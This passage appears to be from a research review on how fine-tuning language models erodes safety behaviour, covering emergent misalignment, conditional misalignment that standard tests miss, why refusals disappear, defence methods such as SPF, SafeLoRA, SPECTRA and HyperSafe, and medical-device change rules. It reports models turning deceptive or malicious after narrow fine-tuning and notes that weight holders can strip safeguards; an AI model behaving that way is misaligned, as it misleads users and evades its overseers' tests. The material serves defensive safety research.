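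*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports significant misalignment in GPT-4o after training on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, and a reviewer is more likely to overlook subtle errors. Training on bad answers isn't ordinary fine-tuning, but a company could collect them by accident, for example from an old support archive full of mistakes.

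Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but its size varies widely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the original experiment with GPT-4o and found an increase of 13.4 percentage points on a general alignment benchmark and 23.1 on deception. It also cites an earlier study in which training on insecure code caused no misalignment in Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size and from the same company as one that Betley and colleagues found vulnerable. To avoid mistaking chance for an effect, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* trained each of its open models with two seeds and called the effect consistent only if it was significant both times.

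Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning helped to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds more widely, a developer could use this activity to decide which questions to test most thoroughly.

Standard tests can miss misalignment caused by fine-tuning. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on mixtures of insecure code and examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The DeepSeek-V3.1 models looked aligned in the standard test at every mixture. But they gave misaligned answers when the system prompt concerned coding, and did so more often as the share of insecure code rose. The same pattern occurred in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Tests after fine-tuning should therefore include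 situations that resemble the training data, even when they check for behaviour unrelated to the fine-tuning task.

Most studies also report only a single rate of misaligned answers, often on just eight questions, which can hide changes in particular behaviours. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) examined 104 combinations of model and training dataset and measured eight kinds of behaviour separately. The single rate correlated well with the overall amount of change (0.84). But it was zero after training on one dataset of insecure code, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18, and zero after training on a dataset of faulty mathematics, although deception had shifted by 0.31. Among pairs with similar overall rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

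When a model accepts images, testing it only with text can understate the misalignment caused by fine-tuning. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B on 1,500 examples from a collection of about 1,800 pictures of faces with racially stereotyped comments. A judge then scored the model's replies to unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the researchers kept the worst of three replies. The average rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on 250 questions about images, but reached only 41.2 on 150 questions without images.

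The gap was even wider when LoRA trained fewer additional weights, at 39.1 with images and 1.2 without, so a text-only test would have found almost nothing wrong. The paper gives the same figure, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a different experiment in which only 10% of the training data were harmful, so one of the two may be a mistake. The tests with and without images also used different questions, which could explain some of the gap. Still, a developer who adapts a model for use with images should test it with images.

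### Why refusals disappear

Bad training answers make emergent misalignment less surprising. It is harder to understand why harmless answers would stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) caused a severe loss of safety behaviour by training on only 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. They fine-tuned two models, either by changing all the weights or with LoRA, and averaged the results over two seeds. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded and the score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

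| Model and method | Harmful requests that succeeded: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

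Fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 examples left both models at least as safe as before. After 5,000 examples, Llama had lost much of its safety even with LoRA, while Qwen had lost little.

One explanation for why fine-tuning can weaken refusals is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a reply. A reply that begins with an apology usually goes on to refuse, and one that begins helpfully usually goes on to help. Ordinary training data contain many helpful openings and hardly any apologies, so fine-tuning on them could make the model begin helpfully where it used to apologise, and then go on to help.

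Guo and colleagues gave two versions of Llama extra safety training, one with 256 examples and the other with about 10,000. Both then refused every harmful request in the test. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, 85.7% of the requests succeeded against the first version and 59.6% against the second. Forcing each reply to begin with an apology, without changing any weights, reduced these rates to 34.9% and 2.1%. The models could therefore still refuse in most cases if the reply began the right way. But about a third of the requests still succeeded against the first version, so a change in the opening words can't fully explain the loss of refusals.

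**Disrupted routing.** Guo and colleagues propose that a model already recognises harmful subjects before its safety training, which then connects, or routes, this recognition to a refusal. In their account, fine-tuning disrupts this connection but leaves the recognition intact.

To find the damage, they measured how sensitive refusals are to small weight changes in each part of the network. For N harmful requests, they computed

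F = (1/N) · Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

where gᵢ lists how quickly the log-probability of refusing request i changes as each weight in that part changes. The largest eigenvalue of F measures the sensitivity in the direction where it is greatest. After 100 ordinary examples, this value had fallen in the middle layers but risen to 11.2 times its earlier level in one component of the last layer. In a comparison with a different skill, answering science questions, it rose only to about 1.2 times.

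They then ran the fine-tuned model on harmful requests while replacing its internal signal at one layer with the signal from the model before fine-tuning. At the last layer, this restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. Such a high figure is to be expected, because the network computes the first token directly from that layer's signal, so replacing it is almost the same as replacing the answer. The results from earlier layers are more informative. Replacing the signal there had a smaller effect, although it should have repaired the model if fine-tuning had mainly damaged the early recognition of harmful requests.

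The model also recovered quickly. After it had been trained on 100 ordinary examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the success rate back to zero. This suggests that fine-tuning had left intact at least some of what the model needs to refuse.

These experiments also count against an older explanation, that safety is lost because of a few unusual training examples whose weight changes conflict with it. Guo and colleagues used two methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. After training on these examples, 53% to 71% of harmful requests still succeeded, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. Conflict may make the loss of safety worse, but the loss still occurs when there is little conflict.

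Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Training a model to answer these questions teaches it to replace refusals with answers, and it may then also answer requests it should refuse. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that this happens only if the training examples require a large enough change from refusing to answering and share no superficial feature that would let the model learn a narrow exception.

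In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on two sets of harmless examples. The original model refused 91% of the questions in one set and 94% in the other, so both required a similar change. The model failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests after training on the set with no easy shortcut, but only 5% after training on the set with one.

Another experiment varied the size of the change while keeping the target answers the same. The original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the questions in four matched sets. After it was trained on each set, its replies to harmful requests had average harmfulness scores of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 5. These experiments used one seed each, so the small increase from 1.62 to 1.72 could be due to chance, but the contrast between 69% and 5% is unlikely to be.

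Training on ordinary Alpaca data did no measurable harm in this last experiment, where the score went from 1.01 to 1.00. Guo and colleagues had caused a collapse with the same kind of data, but mainly when they changed all the weights. They also found no loss when they used LoRA on a small dataset, as Wang and colleagues did. The explanations may therefore apply to different situations. Aggressive training seems to damage refusals regardless of the data, while gentle training seems to do so mainly when the data discourage refusal.

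A clinic could do the second without meaning any harm. If its model is too cautious about drug doses, the obvious remedy is to train it on harmless questions that it currently refuses. Checking the training data for harmful content wouldn't reveal the risk, because the data contains none.

### What a safety score means when ability has changed

The judge sees only the replies, and fine-tuning may have changed the model's ability to write them. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, changing all of Llama's weights lowered its exam score by almost 14 points after 100 examples and brought it close to guessing after 5,000. A developer who checked would be unlikely to release that model, so its refusal rate has little practical importance. (Qwen is a stronger case, because it lost less than five points after 100 examples and most of its refusals.)

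Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers often choose training settings arbitrarily. They propose choosing settings that give good results on a measurable task, as a practitioner would, and then measuring safety. The Alpaca dataset is unsuitable for this because it has no standard measure of success. A model that stays safe after training on Alpaca may have learned very little.

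They fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers, using LoRA, and kept the most accurate version of each. Accuracy rose in all 16 combinations of model and task, in one case from 19% to 69%. For the safety test, Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content, judged replies to 1,840 questions from four benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of replies it classified as harmful.

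| Model | Before | School mathematics | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | True/false reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The harmful share fell in five of the 16 cases and rose by less than two points in another seven. So fine-tuning that achieves a real goal can leave safety roughly unchanged, at least by this measure. Qwen3-4B seems to have become much safer after training on mathematics.

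The two largest increases, both on multiple-choice science, are misleading. The training answers in that task were single letters, and the Qwen models started to answer safety questions with single letters too. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, although a reply of "C" cannot help anyone commit a crime. The models had lost the ability to write a normal reply, and this was measured as a loss of safety. Very short replies could also produce false improvements. Qwen3-4B's harmful share fell from 27.0% to 5.2% after training on true/false questions, and some of that drop may come from replies too short to contain anything harmful.

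**The judge and the questions also matter.** Llama Guard detects harmful content, whereas the judge that comes with SORRY-Bench checks whether the model complied with the request. For Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, harmfulness fell between the first and last epochs while compliance rose, so the two judges support opposite conclusions. Fraser and colleagues had seen how this can happen when one of their models "complied" with a request for political insults by writing a harmless remark about the economy.

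Even with the same judge, whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer can depend on the benchmark. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on the SORRY-Bench questions but less safe on another set of clearly harmful requests.

The studies also disagree on the effect of longer training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose during the first two epochs and then declined, though they don't yet know why. Fraser and colleagues found that it kept rising or stayed high. The two groups used different models, tasks and judges, so a developer can't decide when to stop training from these conflicting results alone.

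Single-letter replies can't explain the increases that Qi and colleagues found in the earlier experiments, because Alpaca and Dolly contain full written answers. But a single score can't distinguish a model that has become willing to help with crimes from one that has become incoherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity as well, which measures how improbable a text is according to another language model and so helps to reveal nonsense. They also suggest putting safety questions in the format of the new task, so that a model trained to choose between four options has to choose between safe and harmful ones.

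## Methods for keeping safety behaviour through fine-tuning

The simplest defence is to mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Ten such examples were enough to restore a damaged model's refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments, but mixing them in during fine-tuning has limited effect. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries. After five passes through the data, 28.5% of harmful requests succeeded with ordinary training and 20.0% with safety examples mixed in. After 20 passes, the figures were 45.0% and 38.5%. The developer must also choose the weight of the safety examples in advance, and the right weight can differ between tasks.

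Newer methods change the training steps, repair the weights afterwards, or check requests while the model runs.

### Removing the part of a step that reduces safety

The gradient g of the task loss lists how quickly the loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Let s be the gradient of a safety loss, scaled to length 1, where the safety loss is low when the model gives refusals a high probability. If g·s is negative, a training step that lowers the task loss also raises the safety loss.

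Zhang and colleagues' method, Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning (SPF), removes the conflicting part. With a single safety direction, it would replace g with

g − (g·s)s

whenever g·s is negative, and otherwise leave g alone. Suppose s = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (2, −4). Then g·s = −2, and the corrected gradient is (3.2, −2.4), which is at right angles to s. A small step now leaves the safety loss unchanged, and the task loss still falls 80% as fast as before.

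In practice, SPF removes several directions at once. It arranges the gradients for each block of weights as matrices, finds the k strongest directions of the safety gradient, and makes them the columns of a matrix U. It then replaces the task gradient G with G − UUᵀG. About ten directions were enough, while removing 100 or more noticeably reduced accuracy in mathematics. SPF recomputes the safety gradient at every step from a single example, which pairs a question about bypassing safety checks with a refusal.

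The table gives results after five passes, in percent. The task score is accuracy for mathematics and word overlap with the correct answer for database queries.

| Model and task | Harmful requests that succeeded: before | Ordinary training | SPF | Task score: before | Ordinary training | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 1.5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 76.7 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 23.6 | 29.4 | 1.8 | 28.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
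| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 12.1 | 14.5 | 0.3 | 70.6 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, queries | 1.5 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
| Mistral-7B, queries | 23.6 | 34.5 | 4.2 | 12.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, queries | 12.1 | 21.8 | 1.5 | 78.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

(For ordinary training of Qwen on queries, the paper gives 27.0% elsewhere.)

The models ended up safer than they started, which is surprising for a method that only removes parts of training steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to SPF keeping task steps that happen to agree with the safety gradient. The models may also have started to refuse more requests of every kind, but the main measures wouldn't show this because they don't include refusals of harmless questions. SPF could also be a problem for a clinic that wants its model to stop refusing questions about drug doses, since the clinic needs to train along directions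 that SPF blocks.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound. One step raises the safety loss by at most

L·η²·‖Pg‖²/2

where η is the step size, Pg is the corrected gradient and L limits how sharply the safety gradient can change. This assumes that the corrected step is exactly at right angles to the safety gradient. In Llama, however, the ten strongest directions accounted for only 85% of the safety gradient's squared size, and the bound has no term for the rest. The permitted rise also accumulates over the steps. Even without these problems, the bound would limit only a loss computed from a chosen refusal, which is a long way from a limit on harmful replies.

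### Tighter limits for riskier data

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, let the restriction vary with the training data. Their method, adaptive regularisation, minimises

(1 − β)·task loss + β·distance from the original model

The distance compares the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to possible replies. Its weight for each batch is β = β_min + (β_max − β_min)·q, where q is an estimate of risk between 0 and 1. With β_min = 0.1 and β_max = 0.9, a batch with a risk of 0.05 gets β = 0.14, so the model mainly learns the task. A batch with a risk of 0.95 gets β = 0.86, which mostly keeps the model close to the original.

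The risk estimate can come from a language model that judges replies, or from a linear classifier. The classifier uses the activations of the model being fine-tuned (the numbers its units produce) before that model writes anything.

Goel and colleagues trained five models of 3 to 8 billion weights on harmful examples. Before this training, 0.3% to 8.7% of harmful requests succeeded. After ordinary training, about 97% succeeded. The rate was 1.7% to 9.1% with adaptive regularisation and 4.3% to 14.0% with the strongest alternative method. The team also reports competitive scores on ordinary tasks.

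The method seems less suited to preventing the accidental damage described in the previous section. Harmless training data can also erode refusals, but they get a low risk score, so the method restricts training on them the least. Goel and colleagues report that their method preserved safety with harmless data too, though its design gives less reason to expect this.

### Limiting weights and activations together

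A layer of a network multiplies incoming activations h by weights W. If both change, the product changes by roughly W·Δh + ΔW·h. For example, if W = 2 and h = 3, the product is 6. Changing only h to 4 makes it 8, and changing only W to 2.5 makes it 7.5. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* that a method for keeping safety behaviour must limit changes to both weights and activations.

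To preserve refusals during fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues record the inputs X that a weight matrix in each layer receives when the original model refuses harmful prompts. They then allow only updates ΔW for which ΔW·X is close to zero, so the matrix still gives nearly the same output for those inputs. The restriction no longer protects the refusals if changes elsewhere in the network alter the inputs that the matrix receives for the same prompts. Tightly limiting changes to every weight would avoid this problem, because activations for a given prompt can change only if weights change.

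The second limit addresses this by penalising changes, on harmful prompts, in the activations of features linked to refusals. These features are identified with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

The table gives averages over three tasks: judging film reviews, sorting news and solving school mathematics problems. For each model, it lists the rival method with the lowest share of harmful outputs.

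| Model | Harmful replies: ordinary training | Best rival | Both limits | Accuracy: ordinary training | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0% | 17.6% | 9.8% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5% | 33.7% | 24.2% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2% | 19.7% | 10.1% | 90.7% | 91.6% |

Using both limits worked better than using either alone. The comparison leaves out the models before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much damage remained. Some of the ordinary training may also have used unsuitable settings. On medical questions, Mistral reached 64.5% accuracy with ordinary training and 90.7% with both limits, and limiting training is unlikely to add 26 points by itself.

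### Average and per-prompt limits

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) argue that a low average safety loss, which many methods aim for, can hide serious failures on a few prompts. For each safety prompt, they measure the worsening Δ, which is the rise in the negative log probability of the safe reply. A Δ of 2.0 divides that probability by about 7.4, so a refusal's probability falls from 90% to 12%.

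Suppose 50 of 1,000 safety prompts worsen by 2.0 and the rest don't change. The average worsening is only 0.1, the same as if every prompt had worsened by 0.1, which would reduce a 90% chance of refusal to 81%. If the other 950 prompts each improve by 0.1, the average worsening falls to 0.005, making the failures even harder to detect from the average.

Entesari and Fazlyab therefore use a chance constraint, which limits how many prompts may worsen substantially:

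share of prompts with Δ > τ ≤ α

In their experiments, τ is 0.1 and α is 5%. The 50 failures in the example are exactly 5% of the prompts, so they would just satisfy the constraint. They would still satisfy it if each had worsened by 20 instead of 2, because the constraint limits how many prompts fail but not how badly.

The condition used in training is stricter. Training can't follow a count any more than it can follow accuracy, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace the share with a smoother quantity that is never smaller:

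average of max(0, 1 + b(Δ − τ)) ≤ α

With their settings of b = 10 and τ = 0.1, the expression 1 + b(Δ − τ) equals 10Δ. The condition therefore requires the average worsening, with improvements counted as zero, to be at most 0.005. The example exceeds that limit by a factor of 20. In practice, the method still limits an average, but the limit is very strict, and gains on some prompts can't offset losses on others.

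To keep the weights within the limit, the method makes the smallest possible correction to any training step that would approach the limit too quickly. This is a barrier rule, of the same kind that HardNet used to keep a robot away from obstacles. The rule keeps the weights within the limit only if the gradients are exact, but training estimates them from small batches. The correction also roughly doubles the time per step.

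### SafeLoRA and its rivals on the same data

Entesari and Fazlyab compared their method with several others, including SafeLoRA, which is applied after LoRA fine-tuning. In selected layers, SafeLoRA projects the fine-tuning update onto a set of safety-aligned directions, removing the part of the update outside them. It requires no data or further training.

Three of the other methods act during training. AsFT penalises changes that depart from an alignment direction. SaLoRA instead computes a safety direction once and removes it from every update. SafeGrad resolves conflicts between the task gradient and a safety gradient at every step, so it is the method most similar to SPF in this comparison.

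The researchers first gave each model extra safety training, then fine-tuned it on task data mixed with harmful examples. The table shows the results for Qwen-3.5-4B on school mathematics when half of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

| Version of the model | Harmful replies | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0% | 28.0% |
| After extra safety training | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Then ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% |
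| SaLoRA | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| AsFT | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| Chance constraint | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The model learned no mathematics under SafeLoRA or AsFT, though both preserved its safety. It did learn mathematics under SaLoRA, which preserved no safety. Among the methods that kept harmful replies near the starting level, the chance constraint gave the best accuracy, but this was still slightly below the original model's.

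The starting level is also a weak standard. For Llama-3.1-8B, the extra safety training raised the share of harmful replies from 55.3% to 78.6%, and the chance constraint then kept it at 79.4% in the mathematics experiment. The constraint worked as intended, but the resulting model was not safe.

These results for SafeLoRA, AsFT, SaLoRA and SafeGrad come from outside the teams that developed them, but Entesari and Fazlyab were comparing them with their own method. Peng and colleagues, who also developed a competing method, found a similar weakness in AsFT. Llama-3-8B reached 40.4% accuracy on school mathematics when trained with AsFT, compared with 75.9% after ordinary training.

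Outside tests of the same method can also give very different results. Lisa, an older method that alternates between task data and safety data, appears in several of these comparisons. Two studies, by Zhang and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues, tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with training data that included harmful examples. After ordinary training, about 97% of harmful requests succeeded in both studies. With Lisa, 12.6% succeeded in Zhang's study and 69.0% in Goel's, where training was longer and used only harmful examples. These results are a reason for caution about the scores for SPF, adaptive regularisation, the joint limits and the chance constraint, which all come from the teams that proposed those methods.

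### Putting a refusal direction back

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SPECTRA, which restores something that fine-tuning weakened. SafeLoRA instead removes part of what fine-tuning added.

The method first averages the original model's activations at one layer over harmful prompts and subtracts the average over harmless ones. The difference, r, is a candidate refusal direction. The researchers test many candidates and keep one that makes the model refuse harmless requests when added to the activations and stops it from refusing harmful ones when removed.

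SPECTRA then changes a weight matrix W of the fine-tuned model to

W + α·r·rᵀ·Π·W

Here Π keeps only the output directions that are most active when the fine-tuned model processes harmful prompts. If the layer used to output h, it now outputs h + (α·rᵀΠh)·r, so the push towards refusal is strong only if h already has a large component along r within those directions. With α = 0.5, a harmful prompt for which rᵀΠh is 4 gets a push of 2r, while a harmless one for which it is 0.2 gets 0.1r. The method requires no training and adds no computation when the model runs.

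Chhabra and colleagues applied SPECTRA to five published models that other developers had fine-tuned. The table shows how many harmful requests from each model's field succeeded and how the model scored on one test of knowledge in that field.

| Fine-tuned model | Harmful requests that succeeded: before | After | Field test: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
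| Llama-2-7B, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | 65.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | 68.0% | 66.7% |

The Llama finance model improved by two requests out of 142. The Gemma finance model improved most, but its accuracy on a general reading test fell from 91% to 86%. Each model needed its own settings for the strength of the push and the number of directions in Π.

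SPECTRA hardly changed how often models wrongly refused harmless requests. On a test of 1,000 such requests, the refusal rate changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points, while five rival methods raised it by 5.7 to 98.5 points. Developers should always measure wrong refusals too, because a method that makes a model refuse almost everything would score very well on a test that contains only harmful requests. Chhabra and colleagues compared SPECTRA with its rivals only on wrong refusals, so the comparison doesn't show which method best prevents harmful replies.

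### Filters around the model

A filter is a separate model that reads requests or replies and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Like the guards described earlier, it stays the same when someone fine-tunes the main model, so earlier tests of the filter on the same requests remain valid. But fine-tuning can make the main model's replies look different from those in the tests. For example, Llama Guard classified single-letter replies as unsafe in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments.

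In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) argue that a general filter may miss failures specific to one fine-tuned model. Their method leaves that model's weights unchanged and attaches a small side network, which reads the model's activations as the model processes a request and produces a score between 0 and 1. If the score is high, the system refuses. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

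Training a side network for every new model would take time, so a second network generates the side network's weights in one pass from the fine-tuned model's average activations on 50 sample prompts. Aliev and colleagues trained this second network on models fine-tuned on 18 datasets and tested it on models fine-tuned on four others. They did this three times with different splits, which gave 12 test datasets. The table shows the averages, with harmful replies measured on 700 prompts from the BeaverTails collection.

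| Model and measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With OneShot | With HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, harmful replies | 4.0% | 22.4% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, task accuracy | 47.7% | 69.3% | 54.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2-7B, harmful replies | 3.6% | 19.2% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2-7B, task accuracy | 53.4% | 73.0% | 66.6% | 72.8% |

The baseline, OneShot, was developed by several of the researchers behind SPF and repairs a fine-tuned model by training it on a single safety example. In this comparison, it lowered Llama's average accuracy by 15 points. HyperSafe lowered accuracy by less than one point on average, but by 3.5 points when Llama sorted news articles, probably because the side network refused some harmless articles.

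Aliev and colleagues also compared HyperSafe with Llama Guard 4, a filter with 12 billion weights. Llama Guard missed 6.5% and 6.7% of two collections of harmful prompts and 53.6% of those from BeaverTails, while HyperSafe missed at most 0.1% of any collection. But HyperSafe's training data included other prompts from BeaverTails, which makes its result on that collection less impressive.

The two figures also seem to measure different things. Llama Guard's appears to count every prompt that the filter let through, while HyperSafe's counts only prompts that led to a harmful reply. Even the unprotected Llama models gave harmful replies to only 22.4% of the BeaverTails prompts on average. If Llama Guard's misses were unrelated to the main model's failures, the two together would give harmful replies to about 12% of the prompts. That would still be much worse than HyperSafe, but the gap would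 be far smaller than the one between the published figures.

HyperSafe checks only the request, so it can't stop the emergent misalignment described in the previous section, where a fine-tuned model gives malicious advice in reply to an innocent question. A developer worried about that needs a filter that checks the replies too.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

SPF, SafeLoRA, SPECTRA and half of Peng and colleagues' method all assume that a model's safety behaviour depends on a small set of directions in the weights or activations, and that a developer can protect those directions without losing much performance on the task. If safety depends on the direction (1, 0) and the task gradient is (0, 1), protecting that direction does not slow progress on the task. If the task gradient is (−3, 1), removing the conflicting component leaves a tenth of the progress per step.

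There is evidence that safety behaviour is concentrated in a few directions. Zhang and colleagues found that ten directions accounted for 85% to 90% of the squared size of the safety gradient in three models, compared with 32% to 48% for mathematics and code. One safety example gave mostly the same directions as a whole batch. Goel and colleagues could separate harmful from harmless requests with a linear classifier. (Its AUROC was above 0.9, which means that it gave a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one more than 90% of the time.)

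However, the concentration may arise partly because refusals tend to be shorter and more alike than solutions to mathematics problems. The gradient of a weight matrix on one text is a sum with one term per token, and each term adds at most one direction. The classifier's success supports Guo and colleagues' view that models recognise harmful requests internally, but they also hold that a fine-tuned model can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it.

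*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that safety has a linearly distinct subspace. Peng and colleagues cite it for this claim and for the claim that safety-related representations may reorganise during fine-tuning. They therefore think limits on weights are insufficient. They still use a projection to limit the weights, but they also limit the activations.

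Results from the other methods also suggest that safety and task directions overlap. Zhang and colleagues found that the task gradient often opposed the safety gradient, even with harmless data, which would be rare if the directions were separate. They also found that a safety example about one kind of harm didn't always protect against others, although one general example worked about as well as a batch of 64.

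The comparison by Entesari and Fazlyab casts more doubt on the assumption that a clear set of safety directions exists. SaLoRA forbids movement along its safety direction, whereas SafeLoRA and AsFT favour movement along theirs. The methods don't strictly contradict each other, because they estimate these directions differently. But if a clear set existed and each method had found it, at least one should have kept the model safe while it learned mathematics. None did, though the test used an unusually large share of harmful data.

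Chhabra and colleagues tested a version of SPECTRA without Π on the medical Llama. Adding the original model's refusal direction reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%, while adding the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction reduced it only to 25%. So a direction from the original model can still control refusals after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can also change the layer and text position where the refusal direction is strongest, and all the directions the researchers examined separated harmful from harmless prompts less well afterwards.

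The evidence supports the claim that a few directions strongly influence whether these models refuse typical harmful requests. It doesn't show that those directions contain everything that makes a model safe, or that useful training can always avoid them. For example, even perfectly preserving a refusal direction wouldn't guarantee honesty, because being honest is different from refusing requests.

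### Why none of this is a proof

These experiments show that particular models gave fewer harmful replies after fine-tuning with these methods than after ordinary fine-tuning, as scored by particular judges on particular lists of prompts. Several also show that the methods reduced accuracy on the new task only slightly. Proving such a result would require a formal property, coverage of every input in a stated range, and a verifier that can handle the model.

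No formal definition of harm exists, so each method uses a substitute. SPF uses the loss on one written refusal, SPECTRA uses a direction in the activations, and the chance constraint uses the probability of stored safe replies. A model that refuses in different words could appear worse by the last measure, and a model could also begin with the expected apology and then help. The final scores also depend on a substitute. Entesari and Fazlyab count a reply as harmful if another model's estimated probability of harm is above 0.4, so their reported shares of harmful replies depend on that threshold.

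The prompt lists are also finite, and since researchers choose the prompts instead of sampling them from users' requests, the results don't support even a statistical guarantee.

Even with a formal definition and a stated input range, the models in these experiments would be far too large for current verifiers, as they have between 3 and 9 billion weights. Computing a certified weight region for all the layers of such a model is also infeasible.

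All of these methods work best when the person fine-tuning the model wants to preserve safety. Protection generally weakens as training gets longer or the share of harmful data rises, though much less for some methods than for others. Someone who has the weights and wants to remove the safety behaviour can train without the method or run the model without the filter. A company that offers fine-tuning as an online service has more control, because it keeps the weights, chooses the training procedure and can test every new version before the customer uses it.

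## What regulators require when an approved system changes

Few of the updates described so far come with a proof, so someone has to decide whether the evidence for the old version is good enough for the new one. For medical devices and aircraft, public authorities help make that decision. They can't examine a product again after every change, so their rules specify which kinds of change require new evidence or a new approval. The manufacturer makes all other changes on its own responsibility.

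A change may trigger regulatory requirements if it departs from an agreed plan, alters any weights, gives the system a new purpose or uses a large amount of computation. Each of these conditions is easier to check than whether a critical property still holds.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

Many medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer has to apply again if it later makes a major change to the intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. AI "may need repeated adjustments", according to the National Law Review, and this requirement is a heavy burden for a company that wants to retrain its software every few months.

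Since the end of 2022, US law has therefore allowed a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies, the FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI. It applies to 510(k), De Novo for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices. According to Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, an earlier final version from December 2024 hardly altered the draft's list of suitable changes or the required parts of a plan, but it extended the scope from machine learning to AI in general.

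A plan has three parts.

1. The description of modifications lists what the manufacturer intends to change, such as retraining the software to give fewer false alarms or accepting data from another brand of sensor.
2. The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it. It includes the results that a new version must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the protocol controls the risks, and considers how the changes affect one another.

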